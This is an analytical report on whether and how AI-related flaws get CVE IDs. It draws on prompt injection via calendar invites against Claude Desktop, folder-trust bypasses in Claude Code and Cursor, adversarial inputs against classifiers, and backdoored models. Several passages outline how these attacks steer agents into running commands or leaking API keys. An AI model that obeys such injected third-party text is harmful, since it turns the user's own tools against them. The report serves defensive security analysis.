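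Paz said he had tried the same kind of task with Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. He said those products ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction, while Claude's extensions did not. LayerX sells browser security, which gives it a commercial interest in such comparisons, and it has not published the details of these tests. If Paz is right, a supplier can require approval at the most dangerous step and still keep an agent useful.

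Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code. In his view, this undermined the defence that agents simply work this way. A sandbox could limit what the attacker's program reached, but it would not stop Claude from following the instructions in the calendar entry.

### A user's permission and a stranger's instructions

Anthropic's best argument under the CVE rules is clause 4.1.3.5, the recommendation that a CNA should not treat a well-documented change made by an authorised user as a vulnerability in itself. Installing the extensions and turning off prompts are both changes of that kind. The recommendation was already in the version of the rules in force in February 2026.

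LayerX, however, objected that Claude let a third party's text determine which commands to run. The person who wrote the calendar event was not an authorised user and had not changed any setting. A user's decision to turn on a feature does not excuse every flaw that the feature exposes, as with the programming error in Fernbox's optional image viewer.

Anthropic could reply that this case is closer to Fernbox's test mode, in which an administrator removes the password. With prompts on, the user would have seen the command before it ran and could have refused it. If users were told that turning prompts off would let anything Claude reads trigger commands, clause 4.1.3.5 would probably apply. If they were asked only whether they trusted the tool, the risk of the change would not be well documented, because a user can fully trust the tool without trusting everyone who can send an invitation.

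Under 4.2.7, CNAs should assign CVE IDs whether or not a fix is available, so it does not help Anthropic much that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection. The record could also describe a missing approval step in Claude Desktop instead of a flaw in the model. Anthropic could add that step without solving prompt injection in general.

A CNA that didn't know exactly what the prompts said could reasonably have decided either way, but if it remained unsure, it should have assigned an ID under 4.4.3. The record could have stated that the attack needed a calendar connection, an extension that runs commands, and permission to skip prompts, so users could check whether all three applied to them.

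A CVE record for the calendar attack would have been more useful to customers than EchoLeak's. Microsoft's customers could do nothing about EchoLeak by the time they read about it, but Claude's users could remove an extension, turn prompts back on or follow LayerX's advice not to use MCP connectors on computers where security matters. The CVE rules recommend an ID when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk, which fits the calendar attack much better than EchoLeak.

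### Which prompt injections suppliers accept

In its record for EchoLeak, Microsoft describes the flaw as "Ai command injection" and classifies it with older attacks in which a program treats data as instructions. Microsoft therefore accepts that a prompt injection can be a vulnerability, at least when an outsider can use it to obtain a customer's data.

OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks need not cover prompt injection, because users usually jailbreak an assistant themselves, whereas a prompt injection lets an outsider use the assistant against its user. But most of ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so many prompt injections will still count as server-side flaws and stay out of the CVE catalogue. A flaw in software that OpenAI's customers install would be more likely to get a CVE ID.

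Anthropic also accepts some prompt injection reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*, researchers at Koi Security reported such flaws in Anthropic's official extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. They submitted the reports through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a site that handles vulnerability reports, and the flaws were confirmed as high severity, with a score of 8.9. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to make Claude's Code Interpreter upload a user's private data to his own account. Anthropic now treats such flaws as reportable and urges users to monitor Code Interpreter or disable its access.

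The Koi reports concerned specific extensions that Anthropic supplied, so Anthropic was clearly responsible for fixing them. In LayerX's case, the user would be at risk even if each extension worked as intended. Anthropic seems more willing to accept a prompt injection report when it can trace the problem to one of its own components than when the danger comes from tools that a user has combined. This is a practical way to divide the work, but it leaves nobody responsible for the combination, even though Claude connects the tools.

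Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions that researchers at Miggo had written about a similar flaw in Google's Gemini a month before LayerX's report. That flaw let an attacker use calendar invitations to access and leak private data. Calendars are useful to attackers because strangers can often add text to them, and people expect their assistants to read it.

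### Who could have assigned an ID

After Anthropic's refusal, LayerX could still have sought a CVE ID from MITRE's CNA-LR or from VulnCheck. Anthropic was not yet a CNA in February 2026, so it had no right of first refusal. According to the CVE Program's announcement, VulnCheck's scope includes flaws reported to it that no other CNA covers.

LayerX's report doesn't mention a request to either of them for a CVE ID, and it is unclear whether anyone made one. The missing ID therefore doesn't show that the CVE Program considered the flaw and rejected it. Other flaws in Anthropic's products got IDs during this period. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counted 27 by 12 May 2026, more than two months before Anthropic became a CNA.

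LayerX reported in February that the behaviour appeared unfixed, and Paz told CSO Online that a fix would take weeks and require a full redesign. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since changed how Claude Desktop passes information between extensions. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and directed researchers to its bug bounty programme or a direct submission form.

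Anthropic has been a CNA since July. Callahan describes its scope as software that it develops, maintains or distributes. The word "distributes" could extend that scope to extensions that other developers wrote but Anthropic offers in its marketplace. A researcher who wants an ID for the calendar attack today would have to ask Anthropic first, but could take a refusal straight to a Root because the attack is already public.

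## Coding assistants and the question of what the user agreed to

In the calendar dispute, Anthropic relied on permissions that the user had given Claude at different times. Makers of coding assistants, which write and run code on a developer's machine, can often rely on a single click. Many of these tools ask whether the user trusts a project's folder before starting work in it, and their makers treat a "yes" as acceptance of whatever the project then does. Whether that is fair depends on when the harm happened and what the user knew when clicking.

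### Why opening a project can run code

Developers often download projects that strangers wrote, sometimes only to read them. A project usually includes settings files as well as code, and Anthropic's assistant Claude Code reads one of these files so that everyone on a team gets the same setup. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, explains that the file can also contain hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as after each edit. The file can also approve MCP servers that come with the project. Anyone who can change the project can change these settings, and reviewers tend to check them less carefully than code.

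A folder-trust prompt is meant to deal with this danger. Workspace Trust, which is on by default in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, stops a project from running code automatically until the user approves. Claude Code asks for similar approval when a developer starts it in a new folder.

### Harm the user had not agreed to

In three cases the supplier accepted the report and fixed the flaw within about two months.

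| CVE ID | Product | Reported | Fixed | Record published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor | 16 July 2025 | Late July 2025, version 1.3 | 2 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025, version 1.0.111 | 3 October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025, version 2.0.65 | 21 January 2026 |

CVE-2025-59536 let a project approve its own MCP servers. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this with a harmless calculator program, it opened on top of the trust prompt before they could answer it. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536* attributes the flaw to a bug in the prompt's implementation.

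CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key, a secret code that gives access to an Anthropic account. A project could redirect Claude Code's messages to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent messages containing the key before the user answered the prompt. A stolen key could also let the attacker access files that the victim's colleagues had shared. CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw when the records appeared.

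CVE-2025-54136 affected Cursor, an AI code editor that Anysphere built from VS Code, and let an attacker run a command the user had not approved. Check Point Research found that Cursor tied the user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name and did not check whether the command behind the name had changed. An attacker could add a harmless command to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one. The attacker needed permission to edit the project or the file, which probably helps explain the fairly modest score of 7.2 that Tenable lists. Cursor now asks for approval again whenever an MCP server's entry changes, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025).

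Researchers have kept finding ways around Claude Code's trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a project whose settings made Claude Code skip the prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a project that could pass as a folder the user had already trusted.

### When Anthropic treated an unclear prompt as a flaw

Anthropic also accepted a report about something that happened after the user clicked "yes", which suggests that a supplier's responsibility may not end at that point.

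In July 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu put a hook in a test project and started Claude Code, which showed a prompt saying it might execute files "with your permission". They clicked "Yes, proceed". Claude Code normally asked before running a command, so they expected a second question, but the hook ran immediately.

Anthropic changed the warning and published a security advisory. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the old warning "did not properly document" that clicking "yes" would let Claude Code execute files without asking again. GitLab lists the advisory under a GitHub number and shows no CVE ID, so it is weaker evidence about the CVE rules than about Anthropic's view in 2025, when the company accepted that a user could click "yes" without agreeing to what followed.

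### Cursor's decision to leave the prompt off

Anysphere kept VS Code's Workspace Trust in Cursor but turned it off by default. Imperva, a security company, had warned about this in 2024. In September 2025, Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* showed that a project could run an attacker's code as soon as someone opened its folder in Cursor.

Anysphere answered that users could turn the feature on, but that doing so disabled Cursor's AI features, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). The company promised clearer guidance but did not announce a new default. Cursor's current documentation, *Agent Security*, still lists the setting as off by default and advises people to open untrusted projects in "a basic text editor instead".

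Anysphere cannot blame the user for changing a setting, because the user kept Cursor's defaults. Clause 4.1.3.3 of the August 2026 CVE rules, which covers directly exploitable defaults, therefore favours assigning an ID. Clause 4.1.3.2, which covers surprising defaults, probably does too, since people who move from VS Code to such a similar editor would expect the same protection. Anysphere could now cite the exception for well-documented defaults in 4.1.3.4, as its documentation is clear about this setting. However, the same page opens by recommending that users keep Cursor's defaults, which is poor advice for anyone who opens strangers' projects.

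CVE-2026-63093 also involved a missing prompt. On Windows, Cursor automatically ran a malicious program in a project's folder if the program had the same name as Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. *Cursor 0day* (2026), by the security company Mindgard, reported that no prompt or warning appeared. Mindgard had told Anysphere about the flaw on 15 December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the programme handling Cursor's reports closed a resubmitted report as out of scope, then reopened it when Mindgard objected.

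Mindgard published the flaw on 14 July 2026, before it was fixed, and VulnCheck published a CVE record three days later. In Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Anysphere apologised for its slow communication and recommended Workspace Trust to customers who include malicious projects "in their threat model". Opening a stranger's project is an ordinary part of programming, but this wording makes it sound specialised. In August, Anysphere nevertheless changed how Cursor finds Git, so stopping this attack no longer depended on customers turning on Workspace Trust.

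Anysphere had also changed its mind about two flaws that Cato Networks (2026) reported in February. The company first rejected the reports because its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers, but later reopened them and fixed the flaws, which received CVE IDs.

### Reports that suppliers declined because the user had approved

On 7 May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, a report on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor's command-line version. *TrustFall* found that once the user accepted the folder-trust prompt, a malicious project could start its own MCP server without another prompt. The server had the user's full privileges and could read files anywhere on the machine. All four tools had "trust" selected by default, so pressing Enter was enough to accept the prompt.

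Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. In its view, a user who clicks "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's entire configuration. CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user clicked, whereas the prompt is working as designed if code runs afterwards.

Adversa AI accepted that Anthropic could draw the boundary there, but argued that users were not giving informed consent. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that a project's MCP file could execute code, and offered to open the project with MCP turned off. Anthropic then replaced it with a "Quick safety check" that asks whether the user created or trusts the project. The new prompt says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but does not mention MCP servers or offer to disable them. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name.

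Adversa AI also pointed out that Claude Code showed a red warning, with "No, exit" selected by default, when a project tried to turn off permission prompts for Claude's own tools. It showed no such warning when a project approved its own MCP servers, although these could immediately run any program. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning was an extra layer of defence.

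Anysphere's response to a similar flaw in Cursor makes Anthropic's position look less inevitable. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124* describes how Cursor could run hooks from a project's Claude settings file "without dedicated user approval", which Anysphere fixed in version 3.0.0. The fix is close to what Adversa AI wanted from Anthropic, though many Cursor users would not have seen even a folder-trust prompt.

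Later in May, Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) tested what happens when a permission prompt shows the wrong action. A malicious project led the assistant to request permission to copy what looked like a video file. The copy overwrote the assistant's settings, and the attacker's code ran the next time the user started the assistant. The attack worked on products from six companies.

Google classed the report as a user attacking themselves, and OpenAI's bug bounty programme called it theoretical because the user approves the copy. Anysphere closed it as a duplicate. Anthropic also rejected it, partly because a user who trusts a folder takes responsibility for its contents. A few weeks later, Claude Code's prompts began to show more about where a copied file would end up. Adversa AI called the report "fixed in practice", but its comparison of the two versions suggests the fix was partial. For a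 project's MCP file, the new prompt warned that the file was sensitive but still showed the misleading path.

### Does consent cover only what the prompt disclosed?

One way to judge these cases is to hold the user responsible only for what the prompt disclosed.

| Report | What the user had agreed to | Supplier's response |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 | Nothing yet | Fixed |
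| CVE-2025-54136 | A different command | Fixed |
| Claude Code's hooks | Trusting the folder, with files executed "with your permission" | Fixed |
| Cursor without Workspace Trust | Nothing, because there was no prompt | Kept the default |
| CVE-2026-63093 | Nothing, because there was no prompt | Treated as out of scope, later fixed |
| TrustFall | Trusting the folder and letting Claude Code execute files there | Declined by Anthropic |
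| SymJack | Copying a file | Declined by four of six suppliers |

This principle explains the reports in the first three rows better than Anthropic's distinction between before and after the click, which cannot explain the advisory on hooks. But the principle does not predict how suppliers respond in general. In both SymJack and CVE-2025-54136, the user approved one action and got another, yet four suppliers declined the SymJack report.

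TrustFall is harder to judge. Adversa AI thinks it is "not a close question" that users were uninformed, but the new prompt does mention executing files, and developers know that a program they run can usually read their other files. However, the prompt omits that a program specified in the project will start immediately, without Claude deciding to use it. Anthropic corrected a very similar omission in 2025, so Adversa AI has the better argument, though the question is closer than it suggests.

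The CVE rules are more lenient towards suppliers than the disclosure principle is. If clicking "yes" counts as an authorised change, the test under clause 4.1.3.5 is whether the change was well documented or commonly understood. The explanation does not have to be in the prompt, so Anthropic could rely on its manual. That defence would be weak if the prompt gave a different impression, because users see the prompt when they decide and may never open the manual.

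Suppliers also have a sound argument that some user action must count as authorisation. A coding assistant has to run code to be useful, and developers routinely install and run strangers' software without any prompt from an assistant. If approval never counted, any tool that could run a malicious project would be considered vulnerable.

That argument holds only if somebody approved something. Companies also run Claude Code on machines that automatically check proposed changes to a project, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Adversa AI showed that a stranger's proposed change could start a malicious MCP server on such a machine and steal the machine's passwords. The only person who had agreed to anything was the developer who set up the automatic check, perhaps months earlier and with colleagues' changes in mind.

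### What people do when they see a prompt

Even a complete prompt helps only if people read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at larger, less frequent decisions.

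Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify auto mode, in which software rather than the user reviews Claude's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The study did not cover folder-trust prompts, which appear less often and might get more attention.

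Still, most testers approved the dangerous command even though it was in plain view. Suppliers therefore cannot treat a click as good evidence that the user understood the risk, and researchers cannot assume that a more informative prompt would have protected most users. A fuller prompt would make it fairer to hold users responsible, but it might not make them much safer.

Auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, lets software approve actions, so Anthropic can no longer answer that the user approved those actions. But rule 4.1.6, on evading imperfect detection, may keep some successful attacks out of the CVE catalogue even though no user consented to them. Auto mode probably would not stop the TrustFall attack, because it checks Claude's actions, and the malicious server starts before Claude acts.

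### Fixes that do not depend on reading

Adversa AI proposed a separate prompt for MCP servers, with "no" selected by default, and individual approval for each new server. Both would still depend on users reading the prompts. It also proposed preventing project files from approving MCP servers at all. Developers who wanted automatic approval could turn it on in their personal settings, which a stranger's project cannot change. Teams would lose some convenience, but a malicious project could no longer approve its own server, even if the user clicked through a prompt without reading it.

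Claude Code ignores some dangerous settings in project files, including one that turns on auto mode. Adversa AI reports that Anthropic also blocked the setting behind CVE-2026-21852 in project files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu write only that Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before sending anything. If waiting were the whole fix, a user who trusted a malicious project would still send their API key to the attacker.

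## Whether a trained model can have a CVE

The makers of coding assistants could address most reports by changing ordinary software, such as a prompt or the order in which a program starts. A trained model is harder to repair because nobody wrote its weights by hand. When an attacker can reliably make a model give a wrong answer, some people consider this a vulnerability, while others consider it only the kind of mistake that all models make.

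### Two records from March 2020

In March 2020, two public entries described ways to fool a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as spam and legitimate email. The entry about a single product had a CVE ID, but the entry about most of modern machine learning did not.

CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' incoming mail. The software wrote a model's scores into each message's header, the technical information sent with an email. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker who collected these scores could build a copy of the model, learn what earned a good score, and write malicious emails that would get one.

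The attacker first needed to see the headers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that some customers' mail servers returned messages sent to non-existent addresses with the scores still in the headers. Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection but argued that it mattered little because the company updated its spam rules every five minutes and most customers also used a second filter that adapted to each recipient. Proofpoint added that its recommended configuration would have prevented the returned messages, an early example of a supplier pointing to its customers' settings.

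Customers could act on this record by turning on a check for non-existent recipients or by stopping the software from adding scores to messages. Both remedies changed the application's settings and left the model unchanged.

Proofpoint gave the flaw a CVSS score of 3.7, or Low. It rated the loss of confidentiality from the leaked scores as Low and the loss of integrity as None, so the CVSS score doesn't account for any malicious email that gets through as a result. If Proofpoint had also rated integrity Low, the CVSS 3.1 score would have been 4.8, or Medium. Like LiteLLM's record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634* has only "n/a" in the fields that scanners rely on.

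The other entry, CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163, covers neural networks trained by gradient descent. This standard method adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. According to the note, an attacker who can influence a model's input can make the model misclassify it. Formally, if the model gives an input *x* the label *y*, the attacker can find another input *x′*, within any given small distance *ε* of *x*, to which the model gives a different label of the attacker's choice.

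CERT/CC gave three examples of attacks. Attackers could make speech recognition transcribe words that nobody said, and use specially made glasses frames to make facial recognition identify the wrong person. Researchers had also made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on a closed road. The attacks CERT/CC knew of took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC named no supplier in the note, gave no severity rating, and knew of no specific practical solution. It advised developers to train models on examples of such attacks, which makes the attacks much harder but not impossible, and to add other defences around the model. Developers could use this advice, but a company that had bought a product could do little with it, since suppliers rarely disclosed which training method they used.

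### What a CVE ID for an algorithm would achieve

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), who included three of the note's four writers, then considered what would happen if such flaws did get CVE IDs. They tried to score the flaw in the note and arrived at 10.0, the maximum, because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case and an algorithm can end up in almost anything, including a car that an attacker could crash. They thought the score was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was the problem.

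They also expected scanners to be little help, because no list shows which products use which algorithm. The result could be a set of CVE IDs that nobody ever matched to a real system, or companies could learn exactly which of their systems were vulnerable and have no fix to apply.

Spring and colleagues still saw some value in a CVE ID. US agencies had to repair "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually took to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, and a vulnerability needed a CVE ID to be listed there. An ID might also have brought security staff into contact with machine learning researchers, who usually published attacks without warning anyone.

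An algorithm has received a CVE ID before. MD5, which produces short digital fingerprints of files, was assigned CVE-2004-2761 after researchers found ways to make two different files share a fingerprint. Developers could replace MD5 with a stronger method, but CERT/CC knew of no comparable replacement for gradient descent.

### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

The chipmaker NVIDIA set out the fullest argument against such records in 2025, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA proposes that a model should get a CVE ID only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and if the problem is specific enough to that model for an ID to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no reported attack meets either condition.

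| Attack | What the attacker gains | Where NVIDIA places the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A copy of the weights or the behaviour | An application that allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail |
| Leaked training data | Knowledge of whether a record was in the training data, or the record itself | The surrounding system, which should monitor queries or apply privacy protections |
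| Adversarial inputs, including jailbreaks | A wrong label or forbidden output | An application that does not detect or limit hostile input |
| Code that runs when a model file opens | Control of the machine | The framework or file format |
| Poisoned training data | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour | Possibly the weights themselves |

NVIDIA compares the first three attacks to SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database without checking it and the database runs commands hidden in the text. The flaw is in the website, because the database is working as designed.

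Proofpoint's case fits this argument well. The CVE record names the application that revealed a model's scores to outsiders, and customers could fix the problem without changing the model. CERT/CC's note also fits, since an ID for a weakness that nearly all neural networks share would not help anyone identify a particular product to update.

NVIDIA is less convincing about intended function. It holds that a model attacked with adversarial inputs "applies its parameters as trained", but every model does that whatever it produces, just as every faulty program carries out its instructions as written. By this standard, a model could hardly ever fail. It would be fairer to compare the model's behaviour with what its supplier promised, which is how the disputes over Keras's safe mode were settled. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition includes confidentiality, integrity and availability but omits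 the part about violating "an explicit or implicit security policy", under which such a promise would count.

Some fixes change the model itself. One of NVIDIA's suggested remedies for leaked training data is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a result. Developers often apply it during training, which changes the weights. An application can limit queries to a model that has memorised someone's medical record, but the record stays in the weights, and anyone who downloads them can query the model without limits.

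A flaw in one model can be specific enough for a CVE ID even if all models are open to the same type of attack. Spring and colleagues point out that two web browsers get separate CVE IDs for the same kind of memory error. Each ID is useful because it leads to a particular update.

### What the CVE rules allow

Rule 4.2.3 prohibits CNAs from refusing an ID solely because of the technology involved, so a CNA would break it by rejecting every report about weights just because it concerns weights. NVIDIA's position is compatible with the rule because NVIDIA gives other reasons, such as the lack of a fix specific to one model.

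Rule 4.1.6, the CVE Program's recommendation on evading imperfect detection or mitigation, is a bigger obstacle for researchers. No spam filter catches everything, and without this rule every spam message that got through could justify a CVE ID.

A CNA that received the Proofpoint report today could use the rule's exception for specific flaws. Software that gives outsiders the scores they need to evade its spam filter repeatedly has a specific flaw, while a single spam email that evades the filter would not qualify.

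CERT/CC says in its note that an attacker who can interact with this type of machine learning can "always" fool it, which is a good argument that the exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques applies. But the stronger that argument is, the less specific the flaw is to any one product. If there is no secure way to use gradient descent, rule 4.2.14 requires a single ID covering all affected products, and Spring and colleagues showed that customers could do little with such an ID.

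It is also unclear how far 4.1.6 extends beyond filters. A language model's trained refusals might count as an imperfect mitigation, which would keep most jailbreaks out of the catalogue. A facial recognition system that unlocks a door is harder to exempt. Its supplier sells it as a way to keep people out, so a stranger who gets in with printed glasses has broken an access control, even though the model made the same type of error that a spam filter makes.

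### A flaw in one released set of weights

The case for a model CVE is strongest when many people have downloaded the same weights. Suppose a company publishes a model that websites use to block harmful posts. A researcher finds a short phrase that makes version 2 approve any post containing it but has no effect on version 1. Every website using version 2 has the same file and therefore the same problem, and each could go back to version 1 or block the phrase until version 3 comes out.

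This flaw meets NVIDIA's condition that an ID should help users identify and fix a problem in a particular model. A CNA could also treat it as a specific flaw under 4.1.6, rather than as proof that filters are imperfect. The record could list a supplier, a product and a version. Websites could add their own check for the phrase, as NVIDIA would probably recommend, but they would first need to know about it, and a CVE record is one way to tell them.

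The main objection is the number of possible records. A researcher with a fast computer might find thousands of such phrases, and each might need its own ID, because retraining a model to resist one phrase may leave it vulnerable to the next. The CVE rules reduce the number somewhat, since a CNA that cannot tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should use one ID, and it may keep the existing ID if a fix turns out to be incomplete. Still, NVIDIA's warning about noise applies most strongly here, and a CNA would need to reserve IDs for flaws that are unusually reliable and confined to certain versions.

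Deliberate poisoning is easier to handle. An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data may be able to train a backdoor into it, a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows. NVIDIA accepts that such a model "may warrant CVE-level tracking" because the poisoned weights are a distinct file and the behaviour is reproducible. However, it often prefers checks on where data and models came from.

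The CVE rules allow this exception but do not require it. Under 4.1.8, a CNA may treat a product modified to be malicious, for example with a backdoor, as a vulnerability. Under 4.1.7, it must not do so for general-purpose malicious code. An attacker's secret change to a respected company's model could therefore get a CVE ID, while a model that its own publisher designed to be malicious probably could not.

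Hosted models are also hard to identify by version, because a supplier may change a model every day without numbering each change. A record can use dates instead. For example, the description of the Proofpoint flaw identifies the affected software as Email Protection "through 2019-09-08".

### The AI Working Group and its playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions since 2024. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for April describe a workshop that concluded that nothing prevented assigning CVE IDs to flaws in large language models. Occasional meetings after the workshop grew into an AI Working Group, which somewhat surprised Board members. In August, they pointed out that the Board was supposed to vote on new groups.

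By then the CNAs of last resort were getting the same questions repeatedly. The CVE Program's notes for August 2024 list four topics that the group was considering:

- **AI tools.** The group thought ordinary flaws in AI products were straightforward.
- **Poor output.** It was unsure whether low-quality answers could ever deserve an ID.
- **Misapplied models.** An example was a company that uses a model trained on medical conditions for business decisions.
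- **Changing services.** The group did not know how to record versions of a service that its supplier updates daily.

By October, the CVE Program (2024) had reported in notes from a workshop for CNAs that a language model's poor responses do not get CVE IDs, but that a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could. The program also noted that model providers are seldom specific about what their models will not generate. A researcher may therefore find no supplier policy precise enough to show that a model violated it.

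The group then surveyed people on which AI problems were "CVE-able". When the CVE Program's Board discussed the survey in December 2024, one member called for clear limits soon, because outside organisations might otherwise decide what CVE covers in AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the answers as "surprisingly mixed", even though the survey had asked about specific cases.

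The guidance became a playbook, which fell behind schedule. In April, the CVE Program (2025) expected the group to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal for tags to mark AI-related records. In June, it expected the first draft by 7 July. The group presented a draft to the Board on 1 October.

According to the CVE Program's minutes of that meeting, the draft was for organisations that release products containing AI. It focused on unsafe deserialisation and prompt injection, and was meant to clarify when a flaw should get an ID. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's view, and Erick Galinkin, who helped present the group's work in October 2024, was working at NVIDIA by July 2026. But "most" allows for exceptions, and the minutes do not mention a rule against IDs for models.

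Board members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and they asked for a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since. The August 2026 rules on identifying vulnerabilities contain no specific guidance on trained models. The CVE Program's public forum on AI in July 2026 was about coping with flaws that AI finds in other software.

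CNAs therefore still have to apply general rules to models, and, much as the Board member feared, suppliers have filled the gap with their own policies, such as OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks. If people come to agree on a type of problem that the rules do not cover, 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider updating the rules, but the survey suggests that such agreement was not close.

### How many CVE records concern AI

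Existing CVE records show how CNAs have handled AI so far. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used an actor-critic system of AI agents, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it, to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
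| Adversarial AI, meaning attacks aimed at AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. About two-thirds of the AI-related records describe traditional flaws, which fits the working group's impression that most problems arise around models rather than in them. Disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024 onward. The system also matched these records to NIST's list of attack types, and Maugeri found few records for some types.

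Maugeri's summary gives no error rate for the system. If the system wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as it placed in the whole category. CVE descriptions are short, and Maugeri recommends using the full advisories in future studies. The adversarial category can also include attacks on AI applications, so its total is not a count of flaws in weights.

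*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, 34.6% more than in 2024 and more than Maugeri found in almost five years. Maugeri's study was presented in October 2025, so part of the gap may come from the last months of that year. But Trend Micro's growth rate implies nearly 1,600 records for 2024, so the two studies must also differ in what they call AI-related. Neither count is a good measure of how secure models are, because a flaw that CNAs consider out of scope never becomes a record.

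### Reporting flaws that have no CVE ID

A researcher can disclose a flaw in a model without getting a CVE ID, as CERT/CC did. However, the report may not reach the people who need it, because a scanner will not find a flaw that is described only in a research paper.

Several projects try to give such flaws common names. MITRE's ATLAS describes methods of attacking AI and includes case studies, and the Proofpoint CVE record links to one of them. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies AI failures by the stage of development at which they occur, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents, developed with feedback from specialists at companies including Cisco and NVIDIA.

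According to Zafran, researchers use different words for the same kind of data poisoning, and defenders struggle to write detection rules. Common names solve part of this problem, but a customer also needs to know which model is affected and what to do about it. It is unclear how many suppliers use AVID or ATLAS to tell customers about flaws in their own models.

Coordinated disclosure is hard to apply to models. An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, but participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) asked how this could work for AI flaws that nobody can patch. Keeping such a flaw secret would leave users unaware of the danger indefinitely, but publishing it would help attackers before any defence existed. A fixed deadline is probably the best compromise, since users who learn of the flaw can at least stop relying on the model for important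 decisions. Some participants also worried that AI flaws attract so much attention that companies would prefer not to look for them.

Many suppliers have not told researchers where to report AI vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to mention them, while many companies that build applications on those models used generic policies that did not address AI security.

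A reporting channel alone does not protect the person who uses it. Finding a flaw in a hosted model may take thousands of hostile prompts, which can look like abuse and may break the supplier's terms of use. If a supplier wrote its promise not to sue good-faith researchers with ordinary software in mind, a researcher may be unsure whether it covers jailbreak attempts, or whether the supplier could still close their account.

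According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, disclosure policies and academic research concentrate on technical flaws in isolation, while most AI incidents concern the safety of content. A person who finds that a model gives dangerous advice may therefore be unable to request a CVE ID or find a security team willing to take the report.

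## What governments ask of suppliers

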